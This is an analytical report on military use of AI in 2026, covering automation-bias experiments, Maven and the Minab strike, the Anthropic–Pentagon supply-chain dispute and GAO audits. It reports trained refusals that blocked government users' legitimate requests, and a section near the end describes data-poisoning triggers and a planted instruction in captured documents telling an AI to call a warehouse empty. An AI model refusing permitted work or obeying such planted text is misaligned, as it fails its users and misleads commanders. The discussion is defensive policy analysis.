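Israeli evidence also points toward aversion. *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026), one of its three researchers, reported in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially when many civilians might die. More detailed information closed the gap. The team found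 no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warned against drawing too much from one study. Preferring a human source also doesn't mean that people can spot a bad recommendation. If extra detail makes people more willing to approve a strike, that is an improvement only when the strike is justified.

In a third military experiment, 81 Australian officer cadets watched filmed scenes through the sight of a remote-controlled gun and decided whether to shoot. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues gave the objects on the screen correct labels, incorrect labels or none (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference. However, the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect, and the researchers had warned the cadets that labels might be inaccurate. The result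 still makes sense, because the cadets could see for themselves whether a man was carrying a rifle or a camera.

An officer with a summary of 40 reports has no such view. None of these experiments appears to have tested prose from a language model, and the published trials of language models with military staffs were about productivity. In an experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College, a model sped up mission analysis, but people still had to check its realism and make the final judgement, according to a 2026 account in Small Wars Journal. Tests with Army staff officers, described in Military Strategy Magazine, found that models lacked reliable calculation, geographical reasoning and long-term memory. Neither account reports how often officers missed errors.

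In a staff exercise described in another Small Wars Journal article, intelligence and executive summaries produced with a language model averaged 20 pages, while those from earlier years had rarely exceeded three. At two minutes a page, a commander would need 40 minutes instead of six minutes to read one, before checking any of it.

A more accurate model may reduce uncaught errors by less than the drop in its error rate, because people may check its output less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose an update cuts the warehouse model's error rate from 5% to 1%, but the reviewer relaxes and catches 30% of errors instead of 80%. Uncaught errors would fall only from ten to seven per 1,000.

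### Why generated text is hard to check

A vehicle detector can attach a score to each label, and testers can check whether labels with a score of 0.6 are right about 60% of the time. A language model's sentences usually carry no such score. In the warehouse example, an analyst might have written in March that the building "possibly" held ammunition. If the model drops that word, the officer has no sign that the analyst was uncertain. The headquarters can instruct the model to state its confidence, but would then have to test those statements as it would a detector's scores.

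Omissions, which accounted for most of the unmet requirements in the mission analysis test, are harder to catch. Suppose a report from May mentions that an aid agency has started using the loading bay, and the summary leaves this out. The officer can reliably find such gaps only by reading the source material. Reading 40 reports at three minutes each takes two hours, which may be all the time the summary was supposed to save.

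Asking the model for its reasons is an incomplete check. Its stated reason for ranking the warehouse first may be that lorries arrived there at night. The model generates that explanation in the same way as any other text, and it may not describe the calculation behind the ranking. The ranking may have depended on eight copies of one report that contained the word "ammunition", and the officer could confirm that the lorries existed without discovering this. A better check is to remove seven of the copies, run the model again and see whether the warehouse drops down the list.

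AI agents can also act faster than people can review their actions. If an agent takes 20 actions a minute and an officer needs 30 seconds to review each, after ten minutes the agent will have completed 200 actions and the officer will have reviewed 20. Requiring approval before each action would slow the agent to two a minute. The officer could instead review only high-consequence actions, but someone must define those in advance. If the agent itself selects which actions to refer to the officer, the officer no longer has independent information about the rest. According to the August 2026 review of agent testing, people have the least time to intervene when operations are busiest.

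### Maven and the war with Iran

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the most important recent case, but the public evidence about it varies in quality. In DefenseScoop's paraphrase, Cooper confirmed that his forces used "a variety of" advanced AI tools to sift data faster, but he did not name any system. By the time he confirmed this, his forces had hit more than 5,500 targets.

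CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* draws on official demonstrations, interviews, press reports and unpublished documents from Palantir, the main contractor. Maven Smart System brings drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence together on one map. Image-recognition models put a yellow box around a possible target. A user can select the target, compare the aircraft or missiles available, order the strike and watch the result. CSIS wrote that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

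Much of this does not involve a generative model. The yellow box comes from image recognition, as in the vehicle detector. Maven also has language-model tools that let users ask questions about documents, build assistants and look for patterns in thousands of detections. CSIS reported that Anthropic's Claude had powered these tools up to that point. An anonymous official credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition. CSIS gave no comparable figures for accuracy.

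The evidence that the US military used particular language models against Iran comes mainly from press reports. Fortune (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the military had used Claude in the attack. In June, a senior Pentagon official said that the military had also used Grok, according to an Anadolu Agency report in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026). Neither claim establishes what the model did. Military staff could use a model to translate a document, summarise reports or rank targets, and each task carries a different risk.

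At least one supplier's account gives weak grounds for trusting AI to rank or compile targets. In *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), an Anthropic official told Washington Technology that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists. The company also could not see how the military was using it. The department may have run its own tests, but it has not published any that would resolve the concern.

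The pace raises a fair question about review. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Reviewing each one for half an hour would have taken 500 hours, or about 21 people working around the clock. A large command could manage that, and planners may have reviewed many of the targets before the war. The public record does not show how many people checked them or for how long. Former officials quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) thought the systems had largely worked as programmed but that the people behind them might be unable to keep up.

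The most serious dispute concerns a strike on a school in Minab on the first day. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American attack was a war crime. Bloomberg reported in September that Maven had recommended the site. It cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, who blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relayed these findings, but its headline overstates them by naming only AI as the cause.

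Lawmakers demanded the findings of the Pentagon's inquiry in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by late October. AI's part in the strike therefore remains unconfirmed, and no public evidence shows that a language model proposed the school as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed that a person had made the final decision. If he is right, final human approval did not prevent the error, whatever its source. A reviewer who checks an old database against equally old photographs has no independent information.

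Investigators may be unable to tell whether AI helped with the targeting of a strike unless units record which tools they used. After one strike that killed a civilian, Central Command told Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, that it had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among 85 in which AI had helped with targeting.

### Remedies that can be measured

The Pentagon's research office, OUSD(R&E), set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre. The office's slide deck *Secure, Robust and Scalable AI/Autonomy* describes planned methods for building and measuring operators' trust during design and testing, with soldiers taking part in the experiments. This is the right stage for that work because an interface is easier to change before thousands of people use it. CaTE does not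 appear to have published results on language models.

A simple measure of calibrated trust is the difference between how often a reviewer accepts sound outputs and how often they accept faulty ones. In the example of 1,000 summaries, the reviewer with time accepts all the sound summaries and 20% of the faulty ones, a gap of 80 percentage points. The hurried reviewer who also rejects 25 sound summaries accepts 97% of the sound ones and 70% of the faulty ones, a gap of 27 points. The measure distinguishes the two reviewers even though their overall approval rates are identical.

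Training can improve officers' competence and their willingness to object. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, described NASA experiments in which flight crews with automated checklists followed wrong cues more often and talked less before deciding than crews with paper ones. He wants officers to question AI openly in front of their subordinates and to practise working without it. He acknowledged that nobody knows how strong automation bias will be in Army units under combat stress, and proposed experiments with tired and rested units at the Army's combat training centres. But training does not give officers more time, and even a well-trained officer cannot read 40 reports in 86 seconds.

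Showing sources helps most when the system displays the passage behind each claim, its date and any conflicting report. In the warehouse example, this could reveal the missing "possibly". A list of the reports the summary did not use could also lead the officer to the aid agency. Ordinary software should produce that list, because a model that overlooked a report may also leave it off the list. Longer explanations are less promising because they take time to read and can make a wrong answer seem more plausible.

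Another remedy is to make reviewers form their own judgement before they see the model's. In both aircraft experiments, every participant had to identify the aircraft before receiving advice, so the results may understate automation bias in a headquarters where the model's answer appears first. The method takes a lot of time, but a unit can apply it to a sample. If officers independently assess 100 of the 1,000 warehouse cases and spend 20 minutes on each, the work takes about 33 hours. Disagreements with the model also help the unit estimate the model's error rate.

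A headquarters could measure directly how well reviewers catch errors by planting some. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. The headquarters could alter 20 summaries, say by removing a date or a contradictory report, and mix them with ordinary ones. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors has about a 99% chance of finding at least 12 of the 20, while one who catches 30% would find that many in only about one of 200 tests. Detecting smaller differences takes far more planted errors, and reliably telling 80% from 70% would take nearly 300 for each reviewer.

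As with the vehicle detector, the planted errors have to resemble real ones. The unit must also keep altered summaries from reaching a commander, so for targeting it would be safer to use old cases in an exercise. The exercise should run at the real pace.

### When people and machines do better together

Demanding perfect oversight would set a standard that people working alone do not meet. Suppose that officers without a model make serious errors in 80 of every 1,000 warehouse assessments. With a model, the hurried reviewer would cut that number to 35, and the reviewer with time would cut it to ten. Software also offers advantages in volume. CSIS cites an assessment that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to match a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. In the Air Force's DASH experiments, the best tool produced workable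 plans about twice as often as people did.

These comparisons support using such systems, but the benefit depends on how a force uses the time it saves. If the model lets a headquarters assess 10,000 warehouses instead of 1,000, the hurried reviewer's 3.5% error rate produces 350 errors. That is more than four times the 80 that people made unaided, even though the error rate is lower. The headquarters could avoid this increase by assessing 2,000 warehouses and using the remaining time for independent checks.

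Shereshevsky raises a related concern about correct recommendations. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armed forces have often held back partly because they could find only a limited number of targets. In his illustration, a human team might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day. A reviewer who only checks each target for errors would approve them all, even if the total destruction went far beyond what anyone had previously thought necessary. He and Yuval Shany have considered allowing strikes assisted by such systems only against high-value targets, or presuming a strike unlawful above a fixed level of civilian harm. Either rule would give reviewers a reason to refuse a correct recommendation, though the first would require governments to agree on which targets count as high-value.

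## Who controls a model that a company builds and updates?

An officer who catches a mistake in a model's summary can reject the summary, but only the company that trains the model can fix the model. That company also decides what to disclose about the model, what customers may do with it and when to withdraw it. The US Defense Department therefore needs its suppliers' cooperation to make its AI traceable, secure and governable. In 2026 a dispute over the terms of that cooperation led to a court case between the department and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

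### What a supplier has to provide

Suppose a headquarters uses a commercial model to summarise reports about a port, and one morning the summaries stop mentioning fishing boats. To trace the cause, the staff need logs that record each request, the documents the model read, the model's version and its standing instructions. They also need the supplier to tell them of any changes it made overnight. If nothing changed, the cause may lie in the training data, which the headquarters' logs would not record.

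For the model to be secure, the military must have the right to test whatever the supplier delivers, including by attacking it, and must know who else could have altered it. For the model to be governable, the headquarters must control an off switch. It must also be able to keep working after switching the model off, with either a tested replacement or staff who can still write the summaries themselves.

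The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes who controlled Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers. The department and its cloud providers tested each new version before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision. Once a version was running on the department's systems, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or read the prompts. A monitoring tool scored the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not block anything.

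The department controlled the version of the model it had, but it could not inspect what that version had learned. Anthropic controlled the next version, because nobody can patch a language model like ordinary software, and each update is a newly trained model.

### Anthropic's two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department were looser than its public ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. They were already in force when the department cleared the company for top-secret work and when it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

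In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in emails to Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Anthropic also believed that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

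In January, Pete Hegseth had required "any lawful use" language in all the department's AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not accept the department's terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which treats a company as a danger to national security. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

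Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation of 3 March was narrower and excluded Anthropic from contracts and subcontracts for national security systems. The department then gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* states that no American company had received this designation before. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

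Michael had set out the department's reasons in a four-page memo two days earlier. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He also objected to the contract limits, the company's conduct in the press and its wish for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic had said at a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit.

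Michael's last complaint was that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports in the court record linked this episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

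### Two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. A 2010 procurement law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function.

On 27 August the California court set aside the designation under the 2010 law. It found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and denied the company a hearing beforehand. By then the department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models, a concern about the supplier that no test of the existing model could have resolved. The court found no evidence that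 Anthropic would sabotage its own product, but stressed that the department was free to choose another vendor.

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In one known case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the public version, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem. Anthropic argued that it had no "kill switch", but the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour through each new version and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority also held that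 good intentions made no difference under the statute.

The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. In the passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas pointed out that the department had signed contracts with Anthropic despite the company's public advocacy for AI safety and acted against it only when the negotiations failed.

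Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate", in a list that includes "sabotage", means deliberate and deceptive subversion, not the open enforcement of a contract. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The California court mainly considered whether Anthropic could interfere with a model that the department was already running, while the appeals court applied a broader definition and also considered future versions. Whatever the right reading of the statute, the majority is correct that a supplier can train a new refusal into its next model without wishing anyone harm. But so can every company that trains models, and the department can partly protect itself by testing the new version and keeping the old one for a while if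 the new one refuses legitimate work.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The court had not decided on the petition by late November, and the exclusion stays in force unless the court overturns it.

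### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is about authority. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Amodei. A company that forbids two uses could later forbid a third, and a commander under attack cannot wait for a supplier to respond. If some lawful kind of surveillance is too dangerous, legislators should ban it for everyone. Amodei accepted part of this argument when he wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

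Anthropic's best argument is that a developer may know things about its model that a buyer does not. Amodei told the department that the limits came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". For example, a developer might find that its model, when controlling a drone, follows an outdated order in one of every 200 cases where two messages conflict, a flaw the buyer might never think to test for. Setting a limit based on that knowledge does not take command away from the military, just as an aircraft manufacturer does not take command away from the air force by publishing a maximum load.

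This second argument is a stronger reason to disclose the fault than to forbid the use. If the department had the test results, it could repeat the test, restrict the drone or wait for a better version. With an "any lawful use" clause, Directive 3000.09 would still require realistic testing of autonomous weapons.

The surveillance limit is mainly a judgement about what the law should allow. It depends less on reliability, since even a faultless model could monitor millions of people. Elected legislators have the better claim to make that judgement, but having that claim does not protect people until they act.

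Neither argument explains why the department needed to do more than end its contract. The appeals court's majority gave a practical reason. Contractors had also built Claude into their products, and checking every use would have been slow and uncertain, so Hegseth could choose "a clean break".

### What the other suppliers agreed to

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department around the time of the break with Anthropic. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* and a related company statement, the agreement's terms resemble Anthropic's more than the dispute would suggest.

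| | Anthropic's terms for Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | A usage policy written for the department's work | "All lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and safety protocols |
| Uses ruled out | Mass surveillance of Americans; lethal autonomous warfare | Mass domestic surveillance; directing autonomous weapons; high-stakes automated decisions |
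| Where the model runs | On systems of the department and its contractors | In the cloud only, not on devices in the field |
| Safeguards during use | A monitoring tool that cannot intervene | Safety software that OpenAI runs and updates |
| What the supplier can verify | Nothing directly | Whether users cross its limits |

OpenAI accepted the phrase that Anthropic refused, but kept more technical control. The department's chief fear may have been that a supplier would interfere during an operation, but OpenAI can update its safety software, which gives it a more direct way to interfere than anything Anthropic had. Unless the department negotiated protections that are not public, it seems to have cared more about who has the right to decide than about who can interfere.

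OpenAI considers its approach safer than relying mainly on usage policies. The Decoder objected that "all lawful purposes" leaves plenty of room to get around OpenAI's limits. The main question is what happens when a use is lawful but crosses one of those limits. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, called the safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo.

Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok are also on GenAI.mil, the platform for which the department demanded "all lawful uses" from Anthropic, so both companies have probably accepted similar wording. But the OpenAI agreement shows that a supplier's control depends on where the model runs and who operates the safeguards, as well as on the wording.

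### Objectivity as a reason to buy

In January, Hegseth ordered objectivity benchmarks that were to become a primary criterion for buying models, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*.

A benchmark could measure political slant in at least two ways. One is to count a model's errors on politically sensitive questions with known answers. Another is to compare its responses to pairs of requests that differ only in the political side involved, such as assessments of two parties with identical records in an allied country's parliament. If one side got the better response in 110 of 200 pairs, the imbalance could easily be luck, because an unbiased model would produce a split at least that uneven nearly one time in five. At 130 of 200, luck would be a very unlikely explanation.

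Such scores are relevant to a model's reliability for some military work. An intelligence staff that asks whether an allied government will survive the winter needs an answer that does not depend on the government's politics. But a model can be perfectly even-handed and still get a brigade's fuel consumption wrong or leave a refugee camp out of a summary. An authority that wants to find those errors has to test for them separately. It must also consider who wrote the answer key, because if the key is biased, a model with the same bias will score higher.

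A good score can become outdated even if nobody retrains the model. In 2025 xAI's Grok praised Hitler and produced other antisemitic text. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, told DefenseScoop that this was caused by a change xAI had made to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each user's request. She argued that the episode showed that such models are not objective. In procurement, suppliers should therefore have to announce changes to the system prompt as well as new versions of the model.

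### Corrupted data and planted instructions

Khlaaf warned more broadly that adversaries, as well as companies, can push a model toward a particular view. They can try this before the supplier delivers the model or while it is in use.

Data poisoning happens before the model is delivered. Developers gather much of their training text from public websites, so an attacker can publish material in the hope that they will collect it. The attacker may want the model to repeat a simple falsehood, such as an exaggerated load limit for a type of military bridge. A more dangerous attack plants a hidden trigger, so that the model behaves normally until a certain phrase appears. Ordinary testing is poor at finding triggers. If the phrase occurs in one request out of 100,000, a test with 1,000 randomly chosen requests has only about a 1% chance of including it. The buyer therefore depends on the supplier's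 records of where the training data came from and how it was filtered.

Planted instructions reach the model later, in the documents it reads. A language model receives its user's request and the text of a document as one stream of words, and it may follow part of the document as if it were the request. An enemy who expects a headquarters to feed captured papers into a model could add a line to them telling any AI system to describe a certain warehouse as empty. The line may be invisible to a person reading the page.

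Suppliers can train models to resist such instructions, but the headquarters can defend against them more dependably because it decides what the model may do. A model that reads outside documents should not also be able to send orders, delete files or contact other systems. Ordinary software can enforce that separation, but the model could still produce a false summary, so an officer has to compare important claims with a source that the enemy did not supply.

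### Commercial or purpose-built models

In the same interview, Khlaaf argued that commercial models pose "a much more significant safety and security threat" than models built for military use. She was responding to the central AI office's contracts for four companies' models. Testing and risk assessment normally take far longer than the office had allowed, she said, and it had awarded the contracts soon after the department halved the staff of its operational test office. She concluded from public evaluation results that the four models would probably fall short of the usual defence thresholds for critical work. She wanted independent assessors to check the companies' claims, as has long been the rule for safety-critical systems.

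Khlaaf's case is strongest for narrow tasks such as recognising vehicles, where engineers can trace every training image and test every use. However, she did not name a numerical threshold in the interview.

Defenders of commercial models can reply that a model with full records of its training data may still perform poorly and, for example, overlook a hospital. A company with millions of customers can spread the cost of training across all of them, while a defence ministry has to pay for each improvement to its own model and may wait years for it. In the law-of-war tests by Li and colleagues, a model small enough to run on a laptop broke legal limits far more often than the best commercial model. That gap reflects the models' size and training rather than whether they were built for military use, but a ministry with a modest budget would face the same problem.

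Many products fall between purpose-built and commercial models. Claude Gov is a commercial model adapted for government work, and Holland & Knight suggests that other companies may need separate military and civilian products. Adaptation can remove needless refusals, as the disease-control agency's experience suggests, but the adapted model still keeps whatever the general one learned from its training data. For a task with a short list of correct answers, a purpose-built model is usually better. For open-ended drafting under review, the commercial model's greater ability may outweigh the loss of traceability. When the choice is unclear, a ministry can decide by having the same independent testers evaluate both.

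### Keeping a replacement ready

A military can also lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to the supplier's views on war. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to an October article in Lawfare. The government itself caused this interruption, so an "any lawful use" clause would not have prevented it. A headquarters that relied on one of those models for daily planning would have had to work without it for 19 days.

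In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose a design in which the state controls six things: which outputs may inform which actions, which model handles a task, which version runs, what the system may refuse, what it logs, and who approves an action. They argue that a person who approves every strike does not have this control if a supplier's rules have already determined the options that person can choose from.

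They describe five ways a supplier can gain influence without giving an order. It can build its own policies into the model, change the model, threaten to withdraw it, or withhold the information needed to explain an output. The fifth is habit, as staff gradually adapt their expectations to what one product does well.

In Wei and Shu's design, commercial models only produce analysis. State-owned software tags incoming data with its source, chooses a model, converts the output into a common format and applies the military's own rules. People must approve any consequential action, and the system keeps the records needed to reverse a change. Because the rules and records stay outside the model, the military can replace one supplier's product without rebuilding the rest. Wei and Shu say buyers should ask whether a mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or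 failed certification.

That is a good question to put in a contract, and it fits Hegseth's existing preference for modular systems. But the proposal is conceptual. Wei and Shu have published no working system or test results, and they keep their design's internal methods secret. State-owned software would help most with logs, approvals and sudden withdrawal. It could not reveal a supplier's training data or switch off a refusal that the supplier has trained into the model, although it could send the request to a different model.

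A common format also does not ensure that two models will give the same answers, so each must be tested separately. Suppose a command uses a model for 20 tasks and tests each task with 300 cases, and three specialists each spend five minutes marking every answer. The marking takes 1,500 hours. Keeping a second model ready doubles that to 3,000 hours, and if both suppliers release four versions a year, the total is 12,000 hours a year, or nearly seven people working full-time. A large command could find the staff to do this for its most important tasks, but a battalion could not.

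Users also have to be ready for a new model. Officers who have learned that one model tends to drop dates from its summaries will look for missing dates, but its replacement may make a different mistake. They can learn the new model's weaknesses only by using it for some of their daily work while the old one is still available.

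## Do armed forces meet their own requirements?

Testing each new model, checking summaries against their sources and keeping a replacement ready all require staff. In 2026 GAO, Congress's audit office, published three audits that show how far the US Defense Department has provided for such work. One covered Responsible AI, one covered AI purchasing, and one covered the department's independent weapons testers. GAO examined staffing, guidance and contracts, not how often any system makes mistakes, so the audits help show whether the department can know that its AI is trustworthy, but not whether the AI is trustworthy.

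### Ten uses out of 378

For the October audit, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department: the five military services, three defence and intelligence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Each answered questions about one AI project, between 12 June and 14 August 2025.

| Subject of the question | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | Four said their project had none |
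| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Oversight bodies, set out in guidance | Nine had them or had begun to set them up |
| Oversight activities, set out in guidance | Seven had taken steps |

The answers about requirements matter most, because a contractor has to deliver what they specify. If the requirements for a target recogniser specify its range and speed but set no limit on false alarms, the contractor could meet them all with software that often mistakes buses for missile launchers.

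The four teams did not necessarily break a binding rule, though. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. She also said some of the projects were at an early stage, so their teams may still add such requirements.

The three respondents who answered "don't know" about monitoring may still monitor their systems, but a team that cannot say whether anyone will do so has probably not budgeted for the staff. Without monitoring, nobody will notice when the inputs drift away from the training data. GAO was asking about the period after deployment, so the seven positive answers were forecasts. The answers about risk are ambiguous, since an office that has identified risks may be more careful than one that has found none because it never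 looked.

GAO found that four of the ten AI projects it examined did not build the tenets into their requirements. That is enough to disprove a claim that every AI project in the department does so, but not to estimate how common the problem is. GAO did not choose the projects at random, and it warned that the results do not generalise. Even in a random sample of ten, four such cases would be compatible with a true share anywhere between 12% and 74%. A random sample of 100 of the department's 378 reported AI uses would narrow the margin to about 8 percentage points either way.

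Officials told GAO that the real total was probably higher than 378, and a list that short cannot include every agent users have built on GenAI.mil. The survey also predates GenAI.mil and Hegseth's January memo. GAO updated its case descriptions to March 2026, but the survey answers describe practice under the older policy.

### Three people and a council without a charter

The central AI office has a Responsible AI Division to write guidance and help project teams apply it. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for the division, including an AI ethicist. By February 2026 only three were filled, and officials told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being restructured. The office had reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when it moved down one level, under the research chief.

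There are three people for 378 uses, or one for every 126. They don't have to assess every system, because the services do most of the assessment. But respondents said that more access to people who know the guidelines would help in applying them, and three people cannot give that help to many projects at once.

A working council is supposed to help parts of the department share solutions, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk. Staff in four parts of the department said the council could have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. Air Force officials, for example, were setting up their own oversight of AI and had trouble finding out how others had done it. The council is meeting again, but it still has no charter setting out responsibilities or how often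 it meets. GAO warned that the meetings could lapse again.

In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the 2022 implementation plan were unfinished. GAO recommended giving the council a charter and dealing with the division's staffing, and the department accepted both recommendations by email. A GAO representative told NPR that the department had carried out neither by 22 October. The audit had come out only eight days earlier, so this is weak evidence of neglect.

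The department's mixed record on older recommendations gives a better idea of what to expect. In March 2024 it acted on a recommendation about its AI strategy by adopting a yearly review of whether the strategy needs updating, which GAO accepted as sufficient. It has been slower to work out who belongs to its AI workforce. It planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money to finish, and in September 2025 GAO still listed the recommendation as open. Until the department identifies this workforce, it will struggle to count its people who can evaluate a language model.

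### Fewer independent testers

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, independently assesses whether the department's weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons, including the M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam. Its director reports to the secretary and to Congress, so the services that buy the weapons do not control its findings. The office issued the 2024 manual on testing AI.

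On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop any function that the law does not require and to cut its staff. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, he expected to save $300 million a year and to get the best systems to troops faster. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the June audit, examined the result. It lists these authorised civilian posts:

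| Part of the testing office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Breaking Defense puts the total before the cut at 126 posts, 106 of them filled, so the breakdown seems to leave some out. Even on the lower count, the office lost two-thirds of its posts within a month. By January it had regained 15.

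Its workload fell too, but by less. The number of weapon programmes on its oversight list went from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes had been cancelled or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. There were two or three programmes per civilian post before the staff cut, nearly six in June 2025 and about four in January 2026. These ratios understate the load on each evaluator because some posts are administrative.

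The officers who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had been assigned more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They also had trouble accessing test data for about two months because the department had stopped work on the contract with the institute that stores it. They thought these problems made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". Having fewer testers would not cause a missile seeker to fail in heavy rain, for example, but it could leave the fault unrecorded and the crew unaware of it. The officers based their warning on judgement rather than a count of missed defects, which would be hard to produce because undocumented faults don't appear in the statistics until they cause accidents. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

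Some programmes get no oversight from the office. The department has a fast track for prototypes and quick fielding, called the middle tier of acquisition. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of the efforts on that track, but in February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110. Its officers worried that the services might choose the fast track to avoid testing.

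The cuts affect generative models less directly, since a chatbot is not a weapon programme. But somebody has to extend the office's AI manual to them, and the people best placed to do it now have other programmes to cover.

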